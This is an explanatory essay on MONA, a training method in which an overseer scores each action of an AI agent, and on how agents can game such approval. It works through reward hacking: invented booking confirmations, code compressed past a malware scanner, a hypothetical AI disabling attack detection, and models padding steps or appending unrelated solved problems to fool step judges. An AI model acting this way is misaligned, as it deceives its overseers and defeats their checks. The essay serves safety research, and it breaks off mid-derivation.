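# Can an agent game an overseer's approval of its individual actions, and does the risk fall as capability rises?

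## Training an agent on approval of each action

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting. Most of today's agents are large language models (LLMs) with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Developers can reward the result once a task is over, or they can have an overseer score each action as it comes, according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Scoring each action prevents some dangerous ways of cheating, but it also rewards any action that looks useful to the overseer, even if it isn't.

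### Steps, rewards and credit

If someone asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant, the agent might take four steps: open the restaurant's website, click the "Book" link, fill in the form and submit it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or the environment responds with something the agent could react to. A click counts as a step because the page changes. An hour of drafting followed by one submission is also a single step if the agent gets no response while drafting.

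A reward is a number that the training process attaches to a step. The obvious choice for the booking agent is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the restaurant is holding a table at the end and 0 if it isn't. That number can come from a reliable check, such as looking in the restaurant's reservation system, or from a judge's opinion of the final result.

An outcome reward arrives only at the last step, so the training method has to work out which of the earlier actions deserve credit for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow. In a state s, it looks for the action a that maximises

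r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The first term, r(s, a), is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The next state is s′, and V(s′) is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from then on. E means an average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come, and V applies the same discount to each later step.

Suppose γ is 0.9. When the booking agent clicks "Book", it gets no immediate reward, but a reward of 1 arrives two steps later, so the click is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Opening the photo gallery first adds two steps, which lowers the value to about 0.66. Over many attempts the agent comes to prefer "Book". It learns this from the reward at the end of the task, without being told what the link is for. In *MONA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-optimization"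 and regard it as the source of most of reinforcement learning's power.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

A perfect check is rarely practical, since it would mean calling the restaurant after each of a million practice bookings. An automatic judge might instead read the agent's closing report and look for a matching confirmation number in the notes file where the agent keeps its records. The agent can then get the reward more easily by typing an invented number into the notes early in the task, then reporting a successful booking and quoting that number at the end. The judge finds a match and gives full marks, even though no table is booked for the party of four on Friday.

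This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that receives a high reward. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth and the user rates the answer highly. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total. The invented confirmation number is multi-step reward hacking because typing it into the notes earns nothing without the report, and the report fails without the number.

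Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this hack the same way it found the "Book" link. On some attempt the agent happens to write a made-up number, it receives the reward at the end, and training credits part of that reward to the step where it wrote the number. If the designer notices, they can patch the judge. Otherwise training will keep reinforcing the trick, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that noticing will get harder as agents learn strategies that people can't follow.

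Whether a hack counts as single-step or multi-step depends on how much the agent does in each step. If the agent writes its notes and its report in one step, and the judge scores them together, a fraud that would otherwise span two steps becomes a single-step hack.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and each half of the name describes a change to the ordinary objective. Myopic optimization deletes the future term. Training credits an action with its own reward and nothing that comes later, which amounts to setting γ to zero. On its own this would ruin the booking agent, because clicking "Book" pays 0 on the spot and so does opening the photo gallery. Non-myopic approval puts the foresight back by another route. An overseer looks at the action, estimates how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and that estimate becomes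 part of the action's own reward. Side by side, the two rules for choosing an action are:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: argmax over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ]

MONA: argmax over a of [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ]

"Argmax over a" means the action that makes the expression in brackets largest. The instantaneous reward r_I is the reward the environment gives for the action itself, usually the same as r in the ordinary rule. The approval r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and it replaces the future rewards in the ordinary rule. In practice one score may combine r_I and r_A, and Farquhar and colleagues don't require them to be separate. If the overseer gives "Book" 0.8 and the photo gallery 0.3, the agent learns to click "Book" because a person could see why that would be useful.

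Training on this objective can, in principle, produce a strong agent. If the overseer's scores had equalled the true future values from the earlier sum, 0.81 and 0.66, the two rules would have picked the same action. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent behaves optimally when approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). They also prove that if the approval reflects how well some expert would do from the next state onwards, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume the approval scores have these values. A real overseer has to estimate them, so the agent's performance depends on how good the estimates are.

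Under ordinary training, the agent's typing of the invented confirmation number is reinforced by the reward for the successful fraud at the end. Under MONA, that action gets only its own reward, which is zero, plus the overseer's rating of it. An overseer who sees an agent write down a confirmation number before making any booking has no reason to rate that highly. She can give it a low rating without recognising it as the first half of a fraud, as long as she doesn't see how it helps.

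Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with a more harmful example, in which an agent earns money by sending malicious code past a scanner. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra approval, even if the overseer never considered that it might be a trick.

The MONA paper states the result formally in terms of control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. In a causal diagram, a path of arrows then runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something the agent's objective counts. For an ordinary agent, these paths run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent choosing action i, they run only through the state that the action directly affects, the instantaneous reward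 and the approval for that action. Later states and rewards are excluded because the agent's objective doesn't count them.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking but not for single-step hacking. They hope that other methods can deal with single-step hacks, on the assumption that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that hacks confined to one action do less damage. In their experiments, ordinary training produced multi-step hacks and MONA did not, but they claim only that training with MONA does not encourage such hacks. An agent might still stumble into one, or pursue one for reasons that training never rewarded.

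MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer wouldn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, but advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025.

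### What the overseer may look at

The approval score can come from a person, a model trained to imitate a person's scores, or an LLM judge. An overseer with time to spare can commission a team of researchers or open a prediction market. The agent can also argue for its action before it is scored, though Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. Whatever its source, the score must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

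The scheme fails if the overseer scores actions by their actual results. If she waited to see whether the booking went through and then scored each click accordingly, credit from the end of the task would still reach the early steps through her scores. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to score an action, from most to least cautious. In the most cautious, the overseer asks whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself. In the next, which they usually recommend, she asks how useful the action looks given that the agent will carry on, but she doesn't watch it do so. A less cautious overseer plays the task out in a simulator, by hand or with an AI, and scores the action by the simulated result. In the least cautious, she watches the real outcome and assigns credit just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

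### Where the idea came from

Training an agent on approval of each action goes back to *Approval directed agents* (2014), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the matter at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal. Its decisions are limited by the abilities of whichever of the two is weaker, because an action has to look good to both. Christiano thought the arrangement could still beat a person working alone, since Hugh's deliberation is mostly hypothetical. Arthur can choose an action in a second based on how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, with assistants and computers to help him.

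Christiano's main argument for the design was that it would "fail gracefully". If Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would be half-hearted, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its user. But Christiano also recognised that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. The design also let Hugh use hindsight in his ratings, which MONA forbids.

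Over the following years the idea became known as "process-based supervision", a term people used in more than one sense. Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, published the manifesto *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which contrasts systems made of "human-understandable task decompositions", where people supervise the reasoning steps directly, with systems that developers optimise from end to end on final results. Holden Karnofsky, who credited Christiano with the idea, used the term differently. The researcher Steven Byrnes worked out Karnofsky's meaning in a long comment thread and explained it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*.

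On Byrnes's account, the AI thinks for a while in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. Occasionally, the overseers pause the process and judge how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. Their verdict updates only what the AI did since it completed its previous step. This limits how far back the training signal travels, but not how much thinking goes into one step, so the AI may have brainstormed for five hours in a way no human can read. Byrnes asked whether we would be training the AI to propose steps that look better than they are and answered "Yes we are", though he accepted Karnofsky's view that this particular vice wouldn't lead to catastrophe.

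Farquhar and colleagues published the MONA paper in January 2025 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Byrnes asked under the blog post whether MONA was the idea he had described, and a co-author replied that it was and traced it back to Christiano. Byrnes has since added "MONA" to the title of his own piece. The paper's contribution was to state the idea precisely, explain where the safety benefit comes from, and test it.

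### Process supervision in the narrower sense

In machine learning, "process supervision" more often means feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning, rather than on the final answer alone. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the term this way. This method is easily confused with MONA, but the two differ in how training uses the judge's score.

Suppose a judge scores every click of the booking agent, and the developer trains the agent on those scores with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training still credits each click with all the scores that come after it, so an early action that raises later scores will be reinforced, whatever the judge thought of it. If the developer also rewards the outcome at the end of the task, the agent learns a process that looks good at every step and also secures the outcome, by hidden means if necessary.

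| Method | What receives a score | Which actions that score trains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on an outcome reward | The finished task | Every action in the task |
| Process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning | Each step | That step and every earlier one |
| MONA | Each step, without sight of the outcome | That step only |

A reader asked whether MONA was just process feedback without outcome feedback. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, answered that not passing rewards backwards in time is a separate choice, and the one the paper is mainly about. In the main experiments, the team gave MONA and ordinary training identical feedback and changed only how far back rewards were passed.

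### "Won't this training run basically hack the judges?"

In a January 2025 comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader named Daniel imagined applying MONA at full scale to a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. His hypothetical training run had ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), divided into a trillion actions of about ten tokens each. Three models would use 10,000 tokens to debate each action, with one arguing for it, one arguing against it, and one judging. The judge's verdict would be the reward. On those figures, the debates would use a thousand times as many tokens as the actions.

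He worried that the training run would "basically hack the judges" by producing actions that look good to them but don't accomplish anything in the real world. He guessed at two solutions the authors might have had in mind. The problem might go away "above a certain level of basic capability", or the judges might be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improve whenever the agent does. He didn't say whether the first guess referred to the agent's capability or the judge's. These would affect the risk differently, because a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes but a stronger agent is better at finding the ones that remain.

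Shah replied that his answer depended heavily on the kind of failure Daniel had in mind. The agent in the question sounded to him less capable than a human, and he wasn't sure why anyone would expect such an agent to hack its judge. He granted that an overseer would sometimes approve a wrong click while the agent was booking a restaurant table, but he expected the agent to recover and to end up somewhat inefficient rather than useless. He thought an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps even an LLM, would be enough at that level, without a debate. He also suggested larger steps, of perhaps a hundred clicks each, and letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action but not how the task ends. He took no position on whether such an agent would match one trained on outcomes.

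A second commenter added to Shah's reply, considering stronger systems at or slightly above human level. The commenter favored a debate in which a human chooses between possible next steps while AI debaters point out flaws. The human would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one. This assumes that the human and the debaters together aren't too easy to fool, which the commenter thought "pretty safe" for agents that are not yet superhuman and reason for less than a million tokens. Beyond that, the rater might become so confused that approval no longer reflects real accomplishment, and the commenter left open when this would happen. But the commenter thought the proper comparison was with rewarding outcomes, and had no doubt that a human's approval is easier to hack for the end result of a weeks-long task than for a single step.

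## How an action can win approval without being useful

Under MONA, an agent can raise its score by taking better actions or by taking actions that the overseer overrates. Training pushes the agent towards overrated actions even if it doesn't plan to deceive anyone, because a high score reinforces an action whatever the reason for the score.

### The incentive that remains

Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1, on control incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards but still has one to influence the approval of its present action. In the causal diagram behind the proof, one arrow runs from the action to the resulting state and another from that state to the approval.

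The diagram has no box for the action's actual usefulness. An action can raise approval by improving the task's prospects or by making them look better, and the same arrows represent both effects.

Suppose the restaurant's website has a banner that reads "Reserve now, instant confirmation" above the plain "Book" link, but the banner signs visitors up for a mailing list. An overseer who judges clicks by their labels might give the banner 0.9 and the link 0.8. The agent will learn to click the banner and keep clicking it however many bookings fail, because under MONA a failed booking doesn't lower the reward for the earlier click. Ordinary training with a reliable check on the outcome would correct the mistake. An overseer who sees the page that opens after each click, as Shah recommended, would probably catch it too, but would probably miss a mistake that takes longer to show.

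### How selection rewards mistakes

A judge's score for an action has two parts:

score = true value + error

An action's approval score is the sum of its usefulness and the judge's error in rating it, and training responds only to that sum. It reinforces the highest-scoring actions the agent tries, which tend to be more useful than average and also to benefit more than average from the judge's errors.

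For example, suppose an agent can try 100 actions at some point in a task. Their true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each action at its true value plus an error. The errors have the same distribution as the values and are independent of them, so the judge is no more likely to overrate a bad action than a good one. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 3.5 on average. Value and error contribute equally to it, so the top-scoring action is worth about 1.8 and overrated by about the same amount. The best of the 100 actions would have been worth about 2.5.

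Even if an overseer's errors average out to zero across all actions, the action it rates highest tends to be overrated, because a large error in an action's favor helps it get the top rating. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the lot is worth.

For other spreads, the error's average share of the winner's excess is

σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

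where σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_E is that of the errors. If the errors vary half as much as the values, the share falls to a fifth. If the actions are all about equally useless, σ_V is close to zero and almost the whole excess is error.

As long as the errors follow a bell curve, the agent still benefits from trying more actions, because half of each gain in score is real and the rest is error. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a second judge scores 999 actions in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. This judge is far more accurate than the first on most actions. The table gives the average results for both.

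| Actions tried | Bell-curve errors: winner's score | Bell-curve errors: winner's true value | Rare large errors: winner's score | Rare large errors: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

With 100 actions to choose from, there is usually no overrated one among them, and the nearly perfect judge picks well. With 10,000, about ten will be overrated, and one of those ten is almost certain to win. The agent then gets only the best of those ten, when the best of all 10,000 would have been worth about 3.9. Compared with choosing from 100 actions, the score has more than tripled while the true value has fallen by a third. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will pick when the agent searches widely, which depends on the judge's worst errors and how hard they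 are to find.

Real training makes high-scoring actions somewhat more likely, rather than picking one winner from a batch, and repeats this over many thousands of tasks, so one-off lapses largely cancel out. If an overseer approves a click on "Menu" because her attention wandered, she will probably mark the same click down next time. The banner is worse because it gets 0.9 every time, so training keeps reinforcing the same mistake.

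An agent can win approval for a useless action without understanding its judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes an early case in which a digital claw was supposed to grab a ball. The claw instead hovered in front of the ball, which fooled the human observer. The claw didn't need to know what an observer is. It would have been enough for it to drift into the right spot a few times and for the observer to approve.

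### What the agent knows and the judge doesn't

A more capable agent may be able to exploit the judge's mistakes deliberately instead of finding them by chance. It may know something about an action that the judge doesn't, and choose the action for that reason. Christiano uses the term informed oversight for the task of closing this gap by working out "everything your agent knows about how good a proposed action is".

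Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. Agent B, the overseer, cares about a quantity U. Agent A takes an action y and receives a reward B(y) chosen by B. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, then A can do no better than to actually pursue U. "Efficient" here means that A can't predict in which direction B's estimate is wrong. Once A can predict that B overrates a certain kind of action, it has a reason to take such actions. According to the entry, efficiency is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. For example, a brilliant overseer can still misrate a website's banner if the agent has seen the site before and she hasn't.

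In a long comment exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, pressed Christiano on why an overseer would be at such a disadvantage. Christiano asked him to suppose that an action X works well but that it is hard to discover why. If the overseer approves only of actions whose benefits she can see for herself, the agent never learns X and falls behind agents whose developers are less strict. If she approves of X because it seems to have worked, she is again relying on appearances, and the agent may know why the results are worse than they look.

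Dai guessed that the agent's advantage was a kind of memory, since it has absorbed all its past training data while the overseer starts fresh with each action. Dai suggested that she might be given access to the same data. Christiano agreed that this would help but saw no guarantee that she would use the data as well as the agent does. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters until they produce good actions, and in the process the agent learns to reason about the world. An overseer who studies the same data with some explicit procedure may not learn everything the agent has learned.

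Dai then proposed that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if it had been her own idea. She would sometimes approve of an action with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but she would run that risk too if she made every decision herself. Christiano didn't think the two risks were equal. People who devise a sophisticated plan themselves understand why it works, unless they were lucky or found it with a very powerful search. An overseer rating a plan the agent found by search doesn't have that understanding.

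An agent could knowingly propose a harmful action if it is rewarded for how things look to its overseer. Christiano imagined a user who wants an AI to protect her from attack and rewards it when no attack appears to have taken place. The AI searches for actions that will lead her to conclude that she is safe, and one of these is disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

This user rates with hindsight, which MONA forbids, and Dai objected that his own argument assumed an overseer who rates only what she can foresee. Christiano admitted that he had been moving between different proposals, but pointed out that people often expect an action to go well because similar actions have. Giving up this kind of reasoning loses a lot of performance, but an overseer who uses it can make the same mistake even without knowing how the current action turns out. Dai answered that a person working alone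 could make this mistake too. Someone might try several ways of protecting a network, find one that happens to stop the detector from registering attacks, and use it more because the alarms have stopped.

Christiano's point applies to MONA, which keeps the outcome of the present task out of the score. An overseer who has seen hundreds of earlier tasks end well will still base her forecasts partly on that experience. If those outcomes only looked good, her forecasts will contain the same mistake.

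An agent could narrow the gap by explaining its actions. A remark such as "this banner leads to a mailing list" would immediately correct the overseer's mistake. But if the overseer scores the action after hearing the explanation, training will favour whatever explanations raise the score, including persuasive falsehoods. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that explanations make single-step hacking more likely.

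Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for candour by adding to the overseer's rating a score for how informative its explanation is. William Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. If a frank account would earn 0.2 for being informative but lower the approval rating by 0.5, the agent scores higher by withholding it.

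### Foreseeing the result but not the method

An overseer can also wrongly approve an action because she correctly predicts that it will lead to an impressive result but doesn't notice that the result comes about by bad means. The researcher Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in 2020. In his example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because she predicts that the finished book will sell. She doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda on behalf of AI. Her approval therefore rewards the first step of a long scheme, even though the agent optimised only one paragraph.

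In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) put this objection to Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. Lindner accepted that such an agent could be optimal under MONA's objective. He doubted that training would produce one, because the argument starts from an agent that already plans far ahead and tries to outwit its overseer. Training changes an agent gradually, and each change has to be rewarded immediately.

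Filan replied with a story, which he called unrealistic, in which every small change does win approval. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer predicts that she would approve of it if she tried it, so she approves it now. The next version is a little stronger and gets a little more approval. Lindner found no fault with the story itself, but questioned how often an action that wins immediate approval would also happen to set up a later hack. In an appendix to the paper, he and his co-authors similarly concede that a myopic agent could still find a long hack "by accident" if its first step earns a high reward by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for such hacks.

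Filan concluded that the risk arises when an overseer foresees the high score an action will lead to but not how it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither the hack nor the high score has no reason to reward the action, and one who understands the hack will mark it down. Lindner thought such partial knowledge unlikely in a person who imagines the steps one by one, but quite possible when the forecast comes from a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. Farquhar and colleagues describe such a case using one of their experiments, in which an agent summarises loan applications and must leave out the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the agent had hidden the nationality in the wording of the summary, foresee a high final reward and bet on it. The overseer, relying on the market's forecast, would then approve the summary without knowing about the hack.

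Delegation also keeps the overseer from seeing how a result is achieved. An agent might hand a restaurant booking to an outside service. The overseer approves because she knows the service gets people tables, but she doesn't know that it does so by reserving every table in town under invented names. Filan raised the general case of an agent that runs another optimiser. Lindner answered that an overseer who approves of anything aimed at the right target reintroduces the outcome reward, because her approval then depends on the outcome she predicts. He said designers of approval signals have to avoid this, but that he had no general recipe for doing so.

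### What happened when researchers trained against step judges

Process reward models are language models that score each step of written reasoning. Developers mostly use them on mathematics, where researchers can compare the scores with the correct answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of them as the only source of reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

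One judge, from the Skywork family, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its final estimate was used as the score. During training, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed near zero and never got above 3 or 4%.

The other judge, from the Qwen family, looks for mistakes, and each solution received the score of its worst step. The score reached 1.0 within the first 100 rounds of training while accuracy fell to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematics, so it has no mathematical error, and because it is the only step, no other step can lower the score.

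Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to new problems reworded, without changing the mathematics, to test how much the Skywork judge's scores depended on style. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641, but the trained model's average fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. The other 57% remained after rewording, so it came from something other than phrasing. That doesn't show that the reasoning had improved, and the model's accuracy on its training problems suggests that it hadn't.

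The model in these runs failed to learn, rather than losing skills it once had. The problems were far too hard for a model of its size, and almost all its solutions were wrong from the start. This corresponds to the case in the selection formula where σ_V is close to zero. A good judge could still have rewarded partial progress, but most of what was left to select for was the judge's error.

In the same paper, before training anything, Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions and scored them with the 7-billion-parameter versions of both judges. The scores changed by less than 0.1 in most cases, so style seemed to have little effect. The training run used a smaller version of the Skywork judge, which makes the comparison inexact. Still, testing a judge on ordinary solutions can fail to reveal how heavily it rewards style in solutions optimised against it. The Qwen judge's scores also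 often stayed high when the researchers paired a solution with a different question. They depended mainly on whether the steps were right, and little on whether the steps answered the question.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, against a 14-billion-parameter judge that marked each step as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these marks into a reward. One of them was

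reward = 0.4 · (k / n) + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the judge marked as correct, and y is 1 if the judge accepted the solution and 0 if not. The model learned to split its work into needless sub-steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, spelling out simple additions as several separate calculations.

One wrong step lowers the first term less when a solution has more steps. The term is worth 0.379 if the judge marks one step wrong out of 19, and 0.390 if it marks one wrong out of 39. This gain of 0.011 matters because the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and rescales the differences between their rewards. When all 16 get the same verdict, they differ only in k / n, and rescaling makes even tiny differences large. Of the reward formulas the team compared, this one produced the least accurate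 model.

When a different formula divided each step's mark by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step so that one favourable mark counted in full.

The most damaging trick appeared when the team placed no restrictions on the format of an answer. The model would attempt the problem, then append and solve an unrelated problem that it could handle. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached their maximum (within 50 to 100 rounds for judges that marked individual steps), and accuracy on test problems dropped to almost zero. This is a real example of the rare, very large error in the table above. Ordinary solutions rarely end with an unrelated solved problem, so testing the judge on them would not have revealed the weakness.

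Training with a flawed judge doesn't always have this result. Rahman and colleagues changed the setup to require exactly one answer with nothing after it, and based the reward on the judge's overall verdict. The model's average score across six sets of mathematics problems then rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when it was trained on the known correct answers.

### What carries over to MONA

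Tiwari and Rahman and their colleagues trained models that are small by today's standards with ordinary reinforcement learning, so neither paper tests MONA. How far their findings apply to MONA depends on how steps are divided. By MONA's definition, a model that writes a whole solution without interruption and then receives a single score has taken one step. There are no later rewards to ignore, so MONA is the same as ordinary training in this case. The empty opening sentence, the pleasing style and the appended problem all exploit a judge's mistakes about one piece of text, so MONA offers no protection against them.

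If a developer treats each line of reasoning as a separate step, MONA changes the incentives because each line earns only its own score. Extra lines can't raise the score of a line the model has already written, so the model gains nothing by padding a solution to improve its average. It also gains nothing by putting everything into one step to avoid dividing the score.

Another reason for the collapse to a single sentence is that the Qwen judge looks for errors, whereas a MONA overseer estimates how much an action helps with the rest of the task. A sentence announcing that the agent is about to solve a problem contains no errors but barely helps. A competent overseer asked about usefulness should give it a low score, though she could still be fooled by fluent reasoning that doesn't advance the task.

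In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with MONA, an agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. A language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, and the reward for the code depends on how many of those tests it passes. Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't write ten trivial tests, which are correct and easy to produce. Lindner replied that MONA gives the agent no incentive to prefer them. He also suspected that the judge rated thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a judge that rewarded correctness alone. With such a judge, useless tests would have earned the same approval as useful ones, and the agent's choice would have depended on the habits it had before training.

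In the second step, the agent can cheat without any help from the first. It can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, for some reason more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that MONA isn't meant to prevent it. The code exploits gaps in the agent's own tests, and no judge evaluates it, so this isn't strictly judge hacking. The team limited it with a penalty of 0.002 for every character of code. Special cases for ten tests, at 40 characters each, would reduce the reward by 0.8, when the maximum reward for passing all the tests is 1.

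## When misjudged steps add up to a failed task

An agent can take some useless actions and still finish its task, so an overseer's mistakes matter only if they add up. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah worked through a case in which they don't. The overseer isn't paying attention and approves a click on the restaurant's "Menu" link. The menu page has no booking form, so she should rate going back above any other action there. That returns the agent to where it started. She can see the wasted trip in the attempt's history, so she shouldn't make the same mistake again straight away. This time she approves "Book", and the detour has added two clicks.

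### A walk with wrong turns

A random walk is a simple model of this argument. Suppose the task needs n more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one. At each step the agent moves backward with probability p and forward otherwise, and one forward step makes up for one backward step. Average progress per step is (1 − p) − p, so the expected number of steps is

n / (1 − 2p)

The table gives the results for n = 10. The last column also allows for permanent mistakes, which Shah's example leaves out. It assumes that each step has a 1% chance of ruining the task, for instance because the agent pays a non-refundable deposit for the wrong evening.

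| Chance of a wrong step (p) | Expected steps | Chance of finishing if 1% of steps ruin the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 64% |
| 0.5 | infinite | 24% |

If every mistake is reversible, an agent that takes the wrong step 40% of the time (p = 0.4) can still finish, though it needs five times as many steps on average as a perfect agent. At p = 0.5 it makes no progress on average, and although it would eventually finish, the average wait is infinite. Above p = 0.5 it may never finish, and at p = 0.6 its chance of ever finishing is under 2%. If some mistakes are permanent, taking more steps also raises the risk of failure, because each extra step is another chance to make one.

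### Mistakes that repeat

The walk treats each mistake as independent of the others, but one-off mistakes largely cancel out in training. Persistent mistakes remain, such as the overseer's preference for the mailing-list banner over the plain "Book" link.

If the overseer ignores the history, the agent clicks the banner, goes back, and clicks it again, because that is still the top-rated action on the page. MONA gives the agent no reason to seek out or leave such a loop.

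The same error rate can therefore have little effect or make most tasks fail, depending on how the errors are spread. Suppose a task runs through ten pages and the judge's top-rated action is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent at every visit, the agent needs 12.5 steps on average. If instead the judge is always wrong about one page in ten and always right about the others, the agent finishes in ten steps when it meets none of the bad pages. That happens in about 35% of tasks (0.9^10), and in the other 65% the agent loops forever.

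Language models choose their actions with some randomness, so a real agent would probably leave the loop eventually. An agent that clicks the banner 95% of the time and "Book" 5% of the time will make 19 wasted round trips on average before it gets out. But further training on the same scores pushes the 5% towards zero, so the agent can get worse at booking tables even as its approval rises.

The agent in Shah's example recovers from the misjudged step because it and the overseer can both see the history. The overseer can distinguish a first visit to the main page from a return after a wasted trip, and can give the banner 0.9 on the first visit and 0.1 on the second. The agent therefore learns to try the link when it returns. The banner still adds two wasted clicks to every booking, but it never makes the booking fail.

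This works less well when a wasted step looks like progress. For example, the restaurant's website might have a calendar that shows free tables but can't reserve them. It is sensible to check Friday at seven, then Friday at eight, then a neighbouring branch in case it has something better. An overseer who reads back through these steps sees a careful search, and she may keep approving one more check until the agent runs out of time. Shah's argument is strong for the kind of error he described, which is obvious as soon as it happens, but much weaker for errors that leave no trace the overseer would recognise.

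### How accurate the scores must be

Reinforcement learning theory gives upper limits on the damage that misjudged steps can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove results for the two most favourable cases, perfect approval and expert approval (Theorems C.3 and C.4 in the latest version of their paper, B.3 and B.4 in the first). When approval equals the best achievable future reward, MONA's rule for choosing an action becomes the Bellman optimality condition, the standard test of whether a policy is the best possible.

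The result about experts requires less of the overseer. Here approval of an action is the average reward an expert would collect if she took over after it. Suppose that, out of habit, she starts half her bookings by clicking "Menu" and the other half by clicking "Book". She succeeds in 70% of bookings that start with "Menu" and 90% of those that start with "Book", so her overall rate is 80%. An agent trained on those two numbers always clicks "Book", and would reach 90% even if the expert did everything from then on. The agent also chooses at least as well as she would on every later page, so its success rate can't be lower than hers. Farquhar and colleagues call this a "1-step" improvement over the expert, and plain imitation a "0-step" one.

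In a task with a fixed number of steps, this also rules out the endless loop. An agent stuck at the banner books no tables, so it does worse than the expert. If an overseer's scores lead to a loop, she must have misjudged what would happen after some of the actions in it.

To see how much misjudgment is tolerable, write Q(s, a) for the true value of action a in state s, meaning the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action and acts perfectly afterwards. Write J(s, a) for the judge's score, which in MONA is the immediate reward plus the approval. Suppose that J is never more than e away from Q, for any action in any state. Let a* be the best action and b the action with the highest score. Then:

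J(s, b) ≥ J(s, a*), because b has the highest score

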